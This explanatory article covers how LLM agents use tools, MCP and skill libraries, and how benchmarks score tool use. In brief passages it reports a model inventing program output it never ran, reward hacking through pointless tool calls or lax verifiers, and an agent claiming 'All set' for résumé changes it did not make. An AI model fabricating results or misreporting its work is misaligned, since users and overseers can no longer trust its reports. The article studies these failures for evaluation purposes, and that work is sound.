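# Tools and skill libraries in LLM agents: what they add to capability and what they do to security

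## What are tools and skills, and how does an agent use them?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program, usually called the harness, runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task ends. Examples of harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

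After training has fixed the model's weights, an agent can still gain abilities in two main ways. It can call tools, which are functions or services that the harness runs at the model's request, such as a web search or a database query. It can also load skills, which are stored written procedures, often with accompanying scripts, for a whole class of tasks. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which separate programs offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, according to an update to that post. By the following spring there were about two million public skills, according to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

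Tools and skills both affect the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English, and 200,000 tokens is a convenient round figure for its size. The model cannot use a tool that is not mentioned in the window.

### One task through the loop

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to check the March supplier invoices against the bank's transaction export and list any that are still unpaid. At the start, the context window holds the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions), a list of available tools and the manager's request. Before answering, the model emits a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments, in a format the model learned in training. Here the call might name a file-reading tool and give the path of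 the first invoice. The harness recognises the message, runs the tool and adds the output to the context window as text.

The model has now read an invoice from Nordwind GmbH for 1,240 euros, issued on 2 March. It emits a call to another tool, which searches the bank export for payments of 1,240 euros after that date. The search returns one payment for that amount, dated 9 March and bearing the supplier's name, so the invoice is settled. The next invoice, for 980 euros, comes from a supplier abroad, and the search returns nothing. The model may search again with a wider date range or put the invoice on the unpaid list. When it has worked through the folder, it writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call, the harness shows that message to the manager, and the loop stops.

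Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the loop as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁. The observation oₜ is what the model has received (here, an empty search result), rₜ is its reasoning about it, aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ₊₁ is the observation that the action produces. The model acts only by writing requests. It never opens the bank file itself, and the harness can refuse a request or ask the manager first. The model's only information about the outcome is the returned text. If a fault in the search function drops every payment from abroad, the model receives the same empty result as it would if nobody had paid.

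### Tool schemas and MCP

For the model to write a valid call, it needs to know what the tool does and what input it takes. A tool definition supplies both. The payment search could have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "find_payments",
  "description": "Return bank transactions of a given amount within a date range.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" },
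      "date_from": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "date_to": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "date_from"]
  }
}
```

The model relies on the description to decide whether to use the tool, since it usually has little else to go on. The `inputSchema` follows JSON Schema, a common notation for the structure of data. It helps both the model and the software, which can check a call against it before anything runs and catch errors such as a missing amount.

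A developer could connect such a function directly to one harness. MCP lets a harness use a function that runs in somebody else's program. For example, the bank could run a server that offers `find_payments`, and any harness with an MCP client could use it without code written for that bank. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 specification, defines the messages. The harness sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server returns the result's content and a flag that marks errors. The core of a definition has hardly changed since the version of 5 November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024), which also had a name, description and input schema. The 2026 version adds optional parts, including an output schema.

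A model can often repair its own mistakes when a tool call fails. The specification separates errors in the request itself, such as a tool name that does not exist, from errors from the tool itself, such as a date in the wrong format. Harnesses should pass the second kind back to the model. If the model sends "2 March" where the server expects 2026-03-02, the error message can name the expected format, and the model can correct the date and call the tool again.

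MCP does not specify how a model chooses among tools. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The list of tools may also change over time, so the agent may receive different definitions from the ones a user reviewed.

MCP also leaves a gap that no messaging standard could fill. According to Zhou and colleagues, it solves the problem of interoperability but not the problem of procedure. The server lets the agent search payments by amount, but it can't convey that this office accepts a foreign transfer that arrives 15 euros short because a bank along the way took a fee, and books the invoice as paid. Without knowing this, the agent in the example would reasonably have listed the 980 euros as unpaid.

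### What is in a skill folder

A skill is a place to write such knowledge down. Physically it is a folder, and for the invoice task it could look like this:

```
invoice-reconciliation/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── match.py
└── references/
    └── foreign-payments.md
```

The one file that every skill must have is `SKILL.md`. It opens with a short header between two lines of dashes, and the instructions follow in ordinary prose:

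```
---
name: invoice-reconciliation
description: Matches supplier invoices against a bank export and
  lists unpaid and duplicate items. Use when the user asks to
  reconcile invoices or wants to know which bills are paid.
---
1. Run scripts/match.py on the invoice folder and the bank export.
2. For a foreign supplier without an exact match, read
   references/foreign-payments.md before you decide.
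3. Never mark an invoice as paid on the amount alone. The supplier's
   name or the payment reference must also agree.
4. Stop when every invoice has a status. If the export does not
   cover the whole month, stop and tell the user.
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires little more than this. The name can be up to 64 characters long and must match the folder's name. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional header fields hold a licence, environment requirements and free-form metadata. Another optional field, still experimental, lists tools that the skill may use without further approval. The body has no format rules.

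Skills in circulation are often simpler than the example. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,315 skills from public code repositories and found that 67.5% consisted of a single `SKILL.md`, while only 14.8% included reference files and 8.3% included scripts. It also found that 26.4% had no description, although the format requires one. References to supporting files are also uncommon in the larger *Skillware* (2026) collection, where about 23% of the 138,133 `SKILL.md` files mention a path into one of the standard subfolders. In that collection, 98.7% of the files have the marks that delimit a header, but the count did not cover whether the fields inside were valid, so it does not contradict *SkillReducer*'s figure for missing descriptions.

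### Progressive disclosure

A missing description matters because of how the harness loads skills. Under progressive disclosure, the design Anthropic describes, the harness starts by putting only each skill's name and description into the context window, rather than every installed skill in full. The agent reads the rest of a skill when a task seems to call for it.

In the invoice task, the session starts with the system prompt, the names and descriptions of all installed skills, and the manager's request. The model judges that the description of `invoice-reconciliation` fits the request and calls a file-reading or command-line tool to open `SKILL.md`, which brings the full instructions into the window. When it reaches the foreign supplier, it opens `foreign-payments.md` in the same way. It does not need to read `match.py`, because the harness runs the script and only the output enters the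 window. The code and the thousands of lines in the bank export therefore take up no room.

How much this saves is easy to work out. For the length of a full skill, Li and colleagues give a median `SKILL.md` of 4.8 kilobytes, or about 1,200 tokens, across some 767,000 skills (the figure is from the version of their paper with 87 benchmark tasks). For the length of a description, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, measured the 163 skills in release 2.65.0 of their own library and found a median of 67 tokens for name and description together. For 100 installed skills, then:

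- listed by name and description: 100 × 67 = 6,700 tokens, or about 3% of a 200,000-token window
- loaded whole: 100 × 1,200 = 120,000 tokens, or 60% of the window

If the agent lists all hundred skills and opens one, it uses about 7,900 tokens on skills, roughly a fifteenth of what it would use if it loaded everything.

Multiplying medians underestimates these totals, because a total depends on the mean, which a few very long skills pull up. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, counted tokens in 40,285 skills from one marketplace and found a median of 1,414 and a mean of 1,895. A hundred skills of that mean length take up 189,500 tokens, nearly the whole window, before the manager types anything. The descriptions in Kassis and colleagues' library also have a higher mean than median, but at about 87 tokens each, a hundred of them take up only 8,700. The conclusion holds for any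 reasonable choice of figures, since descriptions in the curated SkillHub marketplace average about 48 tokens by Gao and colleagues' count, and the specification budgets about 100.

Large skill libraries are too big to load in full. In *SKILLALIGN*, Ren, Kang and Zhang (2026) put the full text of a 1,000-skill library at 900,000 to 1,080,000 tokens, depending on the library. They also shortened each skill to a hint of six or seven tokens, far shorter than a normal description, which reduced the same libraries to between 6,000 and 7,500 tokens.

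Opening skill files only when they are needed saves space in the context window, but the files an agent opens stay there while it works. Kassis and colleagues counted the tokens needed for 46 example workflows in their skill library's documentation. The median workflow names ten skills and takes 47,706 tokens, or 24% of a 200,000-token window, with all the skill descriptions and the ten full instruction files loaded. Adding every reference file for those skills raises the total to 225,498 tokens, which is more than the window holds. These totals were calculated from the documents, so they give an upper limit on what an agent could load but don't measure what it would load in practice. They do suggest that an agent must be much more selective about opening reference files than instruction files.

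An agent sees only a skill's description when deciding whether to use it, so a good procedure is of little use if its description is vague. A quarter of the skills in Gao and colleagues' sample have no description, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing them.

### A four-part definition

So far a skill is a kind of folder. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from February 2026, offer a more abstract definition that does not depend on any file format. They define a skill as

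S = (C, π, T, R)

and each letter has a counterpart in the invoice example.

C is the applicability condition, a function that takes the current observation and the agent's goal and returns 1 if the skill is appropriate and 0 otherwise. For the invoice skill, it should return 1 for "which of these bills have we paid?" and 0 for "write an invoice to a customer". In the file-based format, the skill's author approximates this function with a sentence that begins "Use when", and the model, rather than a program, judges whether the skill applies.

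π is the policy. It takes the observation and the history so far and returns what to do next, which may be a single action or a call to another skill. Steps 1 to 3 of the file, together with the script, make up the policy here: faced with an unmatched foreign invoice, open the reference file. Because π may hand over to another skill, the invoice procedure could call on a separate one for currency conversion, and skills can nest.

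T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded. Under step 4, the skill finishes either when every invoice has a status or when the bank export turns out to be incomplete.

R is the reusable interface, made up of the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. In the example, the skill would be named `invoice-reconciliation`, take the invoice folder with the bank export, and return the list of statuses.

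Jiang and colleagues defend the list by removing one part at a time. Without C, a procedure can't be matched to a situation, and without T, its caller can't tell when to resume. Without R, nothing else can invoke the procedure by name, and without π, only a label remains. The argument is persuasive about what a good skill should contain, but it is less clear that the skills people write contain all four parts. The header of a `SKILL.md` file has no field for parameters, return values or a stopping rule. If the invoice skill had no step 4, the file would still be valid, and the agent would have to decide for itself when it was done.

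Other surveys divide a skill into different parts, and there is no agreed definition. Zhou and colleagues use three (a root instruction document, auxiliary resources and applicability conditions), which is close to a description of the skill's folder and has no separate part for termination. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, use six, including the tools a skill needs and the effects it should have. The four-part definition is useful because each part can be asked as a question about any skill, and a missing answer usually points to a practical fault.

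Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, has had a notion similar to skills since 1999, when Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described "options". An option is a course of action that lasts several steps but that the learner can select as if it were a single action. Formally, it is a triple (I, π, β), where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π chooses the actions while it runs, and β governs when it ends. Jiang and colleagues match C to I and T to β. They add the interface R because a higher-level policy picks options implicitly, whereas a skill needs a name and a signature by which other software can call it.

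Skills resemble options only in part. Once a learner selects an option, the option's policy determines what happens next, apart from chance. The policy π in a `SKILL.md` file is written in prose, so it takes effect only through a model that reads and interprets it. Kassis and colleagues point out that an agent may leave out steps, reorder them or skip a stop condition even after it has chosen the right skill.

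### Where skills shade into other things

Other objects in an agent's context, such as plans and memories, resemble skills. Before starting a job, the model may plan to read the invoices, search the payments, and draft the report. That plan serves only this job and disappears when the session ends, while a skill remains available for later jobs. A memory also persists, but it records something that happened, such as Nordwind sending a duplicate invoice in February. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference between memories and skills to the distinction psychologists draw between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something.

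Prompts are harder to separate from skills, since the body of a skill is also text that goes into the context window. Badhe and colleagues distinguish the two by how the text gets there. An instruction that is in the system prompt for every session, such as "give all amounts in euros", is a prompt, while a procedure stored in its own package and loaded only when a task calls for it is a skill. By this test, the same four steps are part of a prompt if the office pastes them into the system prompt and a skill if it saves them in a folder. The packaging matters because somebody can publish a folder, revise it or install one that a stranger wrote.

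`find_payments` is clearly a tool, because it has a fixed interface and makes no decisions about the task. Jiang and colleagues liken such a tool to a system call in an operating system, and a skill to a library routine that builds on it. Stored code is harder to classify. Suppose the agent writes `match.py`, finds that it works, and saves it so that the harness can offer it as a function with a name and an input schema. The model can then call it like any other tool, but it is also a reusable procedure stored for a class of tasks, and Jiang and colleagues expressly allow π to be a Python function. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of such code, and its developers call the entries skills. Badhe and colleagues would classify the code by what it does. They count a bare search function as a tool, and a wrapper that checks for errors, falls back on an archive and tracks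 its progress as a skill. Li and colleagues require a file of natural-language instructions, so the function alone is not a skill under their definition. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it means that two papers on "skills" may have measured rather different things.

More importantly, an agent should treat what a tool returns as data to evaluate and what a skill supplies as instructions to follow. When a tool returns a line from the bank export, the model can compare it with the invoice, doubt it or discard it, but should not take instructions from it. If the model read step 3 of the skill as a fact about bookkeeping and went on matching by amount alone, the skill would have failed. Software can check a tool call against its schema before the call runs, but it has no comparable test for a page of instructions, which Badhe and colleagues class as only partly verifiable before use.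 The context window does not separate data from instructions by itself, either. In the sequence that Anthropic describes, the model opens `SKILL.md` with a command-line tool, so the instructions it should follow arrive as a tool result, just as the bank's data did.

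## How do tools extend what a language model can do?

Tools let a language model get information it lacks, compute exactly, act outside the conversation, and use feedback to correct itself. How much a tool helps depends heavily on the model's training, and every tool takes up part of the context window.

### Four gains

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they cannot contain today's date. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) gave a small model a calendar and tested it on questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. The model answered 5.9% of the questions correctly with tool calls disabled and 27.3% with them enabled. The second score is still low partly because the model consulted the calendar for only 54.8% of the questions. Today's agents face bigger gaps in their knowledge. One task in *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025), which tests agents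 on live MCP servers, is to plan a week-long hiking loop from Denver with park alerts, campsites and daily weather forecasts, which training cannot supply in advance.

Tools also help with computation, where a model can have all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. A calculator raised Toolformer's score on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 14.8% to 40.4%. Newer models do such sums well in plain text, but code helps them in other ways. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another model to label the purpose of the code in solved competition problems. Plain arithmetic was less common than exploration, such as working out small cases to guess a pattern or running through a large set of combinations.

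Tools also let a model make changes in other systems. Without a tool, it can draft a support ticket, but a person has to file it. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes training a model to make tool calls in Atlassian's workplace software. Its verifier, a program that checks whether a task was done correctly, inspects the values in each call and the order of the calls. For example, an agent has to create an issue before it can comment on it. A wrong call may already have altered a record by the time a user sees it, so the user may not be able to ignore it as they could a wrong answer.

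Cheng and colleagues reproduce two attempts at a counting problem that show how feedback from tools helps. The method, Burnside's lemma, divides a total by the number of symmetries, here 32. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, worked in text and reached 2420/32 = 75.625, which cannot be right because a count must be a whole number. It called Python only once, at the end, using code that contained the same faulty assumptions. The code rounded down, and the model answered 75. A version of the same model trained to use tools ran short pieces of code along the way, used each result in the next step, and got the correct answer, 88. A tool call can correct a mistake only if its result can reveal the mistake, and the late call's result could not because the code repeated the model's assumptions and rounded away the fraction. Where feedback is good, a written skill may add less.

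### From Toolformer to ReAct

Schick and colleagues needed training text full of useful tool calls, but almost none existed, so they had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, create it. They showed the model a few examples of calls and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web pages. Software then ran the calls and kept only those whose results helped the model predict the text that followed.

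The measure of help is the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next words a low probability. The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

- L⁺ is the loss on the following words when the model has the call and its result.
- L⁻ is the smaller of two losses: with no call at all, and with the call but no result.
- τ is the margin, 1.0 by default and 0.5 for the calculator and the translation tool.

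Suppose a page contains "400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed", with a calculator call inserted before "29%". The loss is 2.0 without the call, 1.9 with the call but not its answer, and 0.7 with the call and its answer, 0.29. L⁻, the smaller of the first two losses, is 1.9, so the difference is 1.2 and the call stays. L⁻ uses the smaller loss because the wording of a call can itself help the model predict the text that follows, and the filter should measure only how much the result helps.

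Schick and colleagues also report scores for actual calls. A call that divided 735 by 499 came just before the text "1.47 times hotter" and scored 1.59, so the filter kept it. Another call divided 85 by 23 in a sentence about hospital patients that continued with "65%". The result, 3.70, didn't help predict 65, so the call scored −0.02 and the filter removed it. With natural logarithms, a margin of 0.5 means the result must make the next few tokens about 1.65 times as probable on (geometric) average. The loss covers only the next five tokens, with decreasing weights, so a result that helps only a paragraph later doesn't improve the score.

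The rule needs no human labels, but it yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. It also produced each call independently, so the training data contained no examples in which one tool's output became another's input. The model could not rephrase a search that had failed.

Four months earlier, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had shown a way to chain calls without extra training. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a handful of worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions and observations, a loop that agents still use. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it is added to the context, where it can guide the next action. To answer a question, the model might write that it needs a person's birthplace, search Wikipedia, read five sentences, note that the birthplace is missing and search again.

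ReAct, which combines reasoning with search, scored higher than reasoning alone on Fever, a test of checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%), but slightly lower on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read 200 attempts at HotpotQA and found that search had replaced one kind of error with others. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning, which includes repeating the same step in a loop, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% without tools. In a further 23% of ReAct's failures, the search had returned nothing useful.

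Yao and colleagues also reported large gains on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and credited the interleaving of thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that explanation. In its experiments, the gains depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test task, and even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method for planning tasks, but a weaker one to the loop itself, because a model that has to look something up needs to read the result before it continues, however it came to work that way.

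### Training on tasks with verifiers

Developers now teach tool use by reinforcement learning, often after first training the model to imitate transcripts from a stronger model. The model attempts the same task several times with working tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that developers can reset. A verifier checks each outcome and returns a reward, typically 1 or 0. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones.

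In GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, each attempt receives the score

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Cheng and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the denominator. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore choose tasks of medium difficulty. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran a strong model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight times on each candidate task and kept the tasks it solved at least once but less than 80% of the time.

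Training with a faulty verifier teaches a model the wrong behaviour. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires at least that a verifier return 0 on the task's starting state and 1 on a correctly completed one. A verifier that only checks whether a report file exists could meet this condition and still accept an empty file, so the developers also test whether each verifier checks what the instruction asks for. For office-style tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines code that checks database values and file formats with a language model that grades the open-ended parts.

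The form of the reward also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that training a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a search tool raised its average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. Giving partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact answers, which gave the worst result even when measured by exact answers. The study used only one model, one training corpus and three random seeds, so the finding may not generalise, but it is plausible because a small model that rarely gets a full answer right would often produce groups of attempts with no successes to reward.

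Cheng and colleagues gave no reward for calling a tool, because a model can earn that reward by making pointless calls. They trained the model on mathematics problems hard enough that reasoning in text alone often fails, and let it learn when code helps.

### The same model with and without a tool

The two models Cheng and colleagues trained, TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B, also allow a clean measurement of what a tool adds. The team tested both models on five sets of competition mathematics, with text only and with Python. They ran every question eight times and allowed up to 80,000 tokens per attempt. With Python, a model could make up to 128 calls, and variables persisted from one call to the next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

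| Test | TRICE-30B, text only | TRICE-30B, Python | TRICE-4B, text only | TRICE-4B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7 | 92.5 | 71.3 | 86.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 71.0 | 82.5 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 72.3 | 80.3 | 61.0 | 68.9 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 13.9 |

Python raises the TRICE models' scores by between 7.9 and 17.5 percentage points. Such a gap can overstate the benefit of Python if training with tools has made the model worse without them. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 4B model only on transcripts with tool calls, its text-only score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs that it could not run, made up their output, and often ran out of tokens. Adding text-only transcripts to the training data reversed much of this drop. Without tools, the finished TRICE-30B does at least as well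 as the Qwen model it started from (81.7% against 75.6% on HMMT), so its gains come from Python. TRICE-4B's text-only score on AIME fell by about three points, which accounts for a small part of its 17.5-point gain there.

Giving a model access to a tool does not guarantee better results. Before this training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% on BeyondAIME when reasoning only in text, but 58.0% when Cheng and colleagues offered it Python, even though it made almost no calls. The offer alone seems to have disrupted its reasoning. A comparison with and without tools therefore reflects the model's training as well as the tool, so a poor result does not show that the tool is useless.

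### What tools cost

Every tool definition takes up space in the context window before the agent has done anything. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of an agent connected to five common services, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens, over a quarter of a 200,000-token window. That is roughly 950 tokens per tool, about fourteen times the median length of a skill's name and description in Kassis and colleagues' library. Anthropic had seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

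A long list of tools also makes mistakes more likely. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. An agent that confuses those two could send a private message to a whole channel. Wang and colleagues include this difficulty in their benchmark by adding ten irrelevant servers, with more than 100 tools in total, to every task.

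Tool results take up space in the context window too. If the office manager's agent searches the bank export once for each of 200 invoices, all 200 results stay in the window, and the original request becomes a small part of what the model reads. Li, He and colleagues measured the effect by enlarging the data behind each task about eightfold while leaving the instructions, logic and tools unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, fell from 0.95 to 0.42 with ordinary tool calls.

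### Searching for tools on demand

One remedy does for tools what progressive disclosure does for skills. In Anthropic's version, the developer still supplies every definition but marks most of them for later loading. The session then runs as follows:

1. The harness loads a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the agent uses all the time.
2. When the model needs something else, it searches for it, for instance with the word "github".
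3. The search compares the query with tool names and descriptions and returns the few that match.
4. The full definitions of those tools, typically three to five of them and about 3,000 tokens, enter the window, and the model calls them as usual.

Anthropic reported that a set of more than 50 tools used about 77,000 tokens of context with every tool loaded and 8,700 with search, a reduction of 89%, though its post gives 85%. On its evaluations with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and the later Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic ran these tests internally on its own product, using models from 2025. The newer model gained less, which suggests that better models handle long tool lists better, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

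Searching for tools adds a step, and the search can miss the right tool. For example, a tool described as "Execute order query" may not turn up when the model searches for customer purchases. Anthropic expects tool search to have little benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools.

### Calling tools from code

Tool search shortens the list of definitions but leaves the results as long as before. To deal with those, the model can write a program that calls the tools itself. For the invoices, it could write:

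```python
unpaid = []
for inv in invoices:
    payments = find_payments(amount=inv["amount"], date_from=inv["date"])
    if not any(p["payee"] == inv["supplier"] for p in payments):
        unpaid.append(inv["number"])
print(unpaid)
```

The harness runs this program in a sandbox. Each time the program calls `find_payments`, it pauses while the harness carries out the call. The result goes into the variable `payments` instead of the context window. The loop repeats this for all 200 invoices without calling the model. Only the program's printed output enters the context window, as with a skill's script.

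When models called tools from code instead of directly, Anthropic measured an average fall in token use from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%, on complex research tasks. Accuracy rose only modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a public benchmark for general assistants. Li, He and colleagues found a much larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its pass@8 stayed above 0.90 at every data size when it called tools from code, but fell to 0.42 with direct calls. However, they kept only tasks that this model could solve from code at least once in eight attempts at every size, which nearly guarantees a high pass@8 for code. The decline under direct calls is better evidence, since no such filter produced it.

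Keeping intermediate results out of the model's context saves tokens but can also hide a problem. If a foreign payment arrives 15 euros short, the program above finds no exact match and lists the invoice as unpaid. If the model saw the empty result, it might search again with a wider range of amounts. With this method, it has to allow for that case when it writes the code. Anthropic advises against the method for tasks in which the model should see and reason about every intermediate result.

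Small models need training before they gain from calling tools in code. Before training, the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that Li, He and colleagues tested often scored worse when they called tools from code than when they called them directly. After training on 215 synthetic tasks, each at four data sizes, they scored better with code. The models trained on calling tools from code also did better at direct calls than models trained only on direct calls.

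## How reliably do agents use tools, and what do the benchmarks measure?

How often an agent succeeds with tools depends partly on what counts as success. Suppose the office manager also asks the agent to mark the paid invoices in the firm's ledger. A scorer could check the form of each call, such as whether the date is in the format the tool expects, or the order of the calls, since the agent must read an invoice before it can search for the payment. It could also compare the agent's list of unpaid invoices with the correct list, or check what changed in the ledger. An agent can pass one check and fail another. For example, it may format its calls correctly but search for the wrong amount, or write a convincing report of ledger entries it never made.

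### Scoring calls and their order

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a long-running test of whether function calls have the right form. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) describes BFCL as checking call structure with abstract syntax trees, which separate a call into the function's name and its arguments. Two calls to `find_payments` with the same amount and date therefore count as equal even if the arguments come in a different order, while a call that leaves out the amount fails. The check takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

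Scoring an agent's calls against a reference answer requires somebody to know the right call in advance. That works for a request with one sensible call, but less well for a long task with many routes to the goal. Wang and colleagues add that the 24 tools in BFCL's third version, which span eight domains, were not designed to work together, so its tasks often need only a few steps.

Their own MCP-Bench, the source of the hiking task from Denver, also scores the sequence of calls. It has 104 tasks on 28 servers with 250 tools. A language model wrote the tasks by finding chains in which one tool's output fits another's input and turning each chain into a vague request that names no tools. Software checks whether each tool the agent called exists, whether the call fits the schema, whether it ran, and whether the calls came in a workable order. For the hiking trip, the agent must find the parks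 before comparing their driving times. A second language model grades how well the agent completed the task, chose its tools and planned. The developers shuffle its prompt and average the scores to make these grades steadier.

Both parts of this method have critics. Kamiński and colleagues argue that nobody can work out a fixed list of required tools from a request alone, so a benchmark that uses one penalises agents that take a different but equally good route. Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, object to having a model give each answer an overall grade, because a wordy answer may score differently from a short one that is just as correct.

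### Scoring the answer

Bandi and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, break the correct answer into separate factual claims. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks written by people, on 36 real servers with 220 tools. Each task gives the agent between 10 and 25 tools, some of them plausible distractors, and typically takes three to six calls. A judge model compares the agent's final answer with one claim at a time and gives 1 for a claim the answer fulfils, 0.5 for a partly fulfilled one and 0 otherwise. The average is the answer's coverage:

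coverage = sum of the claim scores / number of claims

The agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, along with the start date and location of the firm's campaign with the highest engagement. The correct answer has five claims, two about the paper and three about the campaigns. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign data on the wrong server and concluded that there was none. The data was in Notion, which the model could also search. Its answer covered two of the five claims, a coverage of 0.4, so it failed.

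With this threshold, an agent can pass with an incomplete answer, such as one that omits one of four claims and scores 0.75. Bandi and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and found that the ranking of models stayed stable, so the choice mainly affects how high the scores are. A bigger limitation is that all the tasks are read-only, so MCP-Atlas doesn't test whether an agent can update a ledger correctly or whether it changes something it shouldn't.

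### Scoring the changed state

A third approach is to inspect the result of the agent's work and ignore what the agent says about it. τ-bench, from 2024, has an agent serve a simulated customer in settings such as a shop or an airline, then compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on five MCP servers: Notion, GitHub, a file system, the database PostgreSQL and the browser tool Playwright. Each of the 127 tasks starts from a prepared state, and a script checks the final state. In one example, an agent had to update an online résumé by removing an old project, adding a new one followed by a divider, a heading and a paragraph, and listing at least three skills. The agent finished by saying "All set" and describing the changes. The script found the new project but not the blocks that should have followed it,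 and it found only one new skill. A scorer that relied on the agent's message might have passed this attempt.

MCPMark's tasks are also longer than those in MCP-Atlas, averaging 17.4 tool calls. The best model in the paper, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, solved 52.56% of the tasks on a single attempt. The paper tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

State checks take a lot of work to write. Each MCPMark task took an expert three to five hours to create, even with help from agents, and the checking scripts average about 210 lines. Toolathlon, which also runs dedicated scripts against live software, has 108 tasks on 32 servers with 604 tools. Bandi and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this type have stayed under 250 tasks, which they consider too few for robust comparisons across many kinds of tool use.

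### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single-attempt score leaves open whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or fails on any task now and then. Two other measures help with that. If p is an agent's chance of success on one attempt at a task, and attempts are independent, then for k attempts

- pass@k is the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds
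- pass^k is the average over all tasks of pᵏ, the chance that all k succeed

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 on each attempt at every task, and makes three independent attempts per task. All three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so pass@3, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 99.2%. But pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is only 0.8³ = 0.512, or 51.2%.

Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as code with a thorough test suite. Pass^k is a better fit for tasks that an agent repeats without supervision, such as an office's monthly invoice check, because every run needs to succeed.

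The second figure changes a good deal when tasks differ in difficulty, even if the average stays at 80%:

| Chance of success on each task | Single attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

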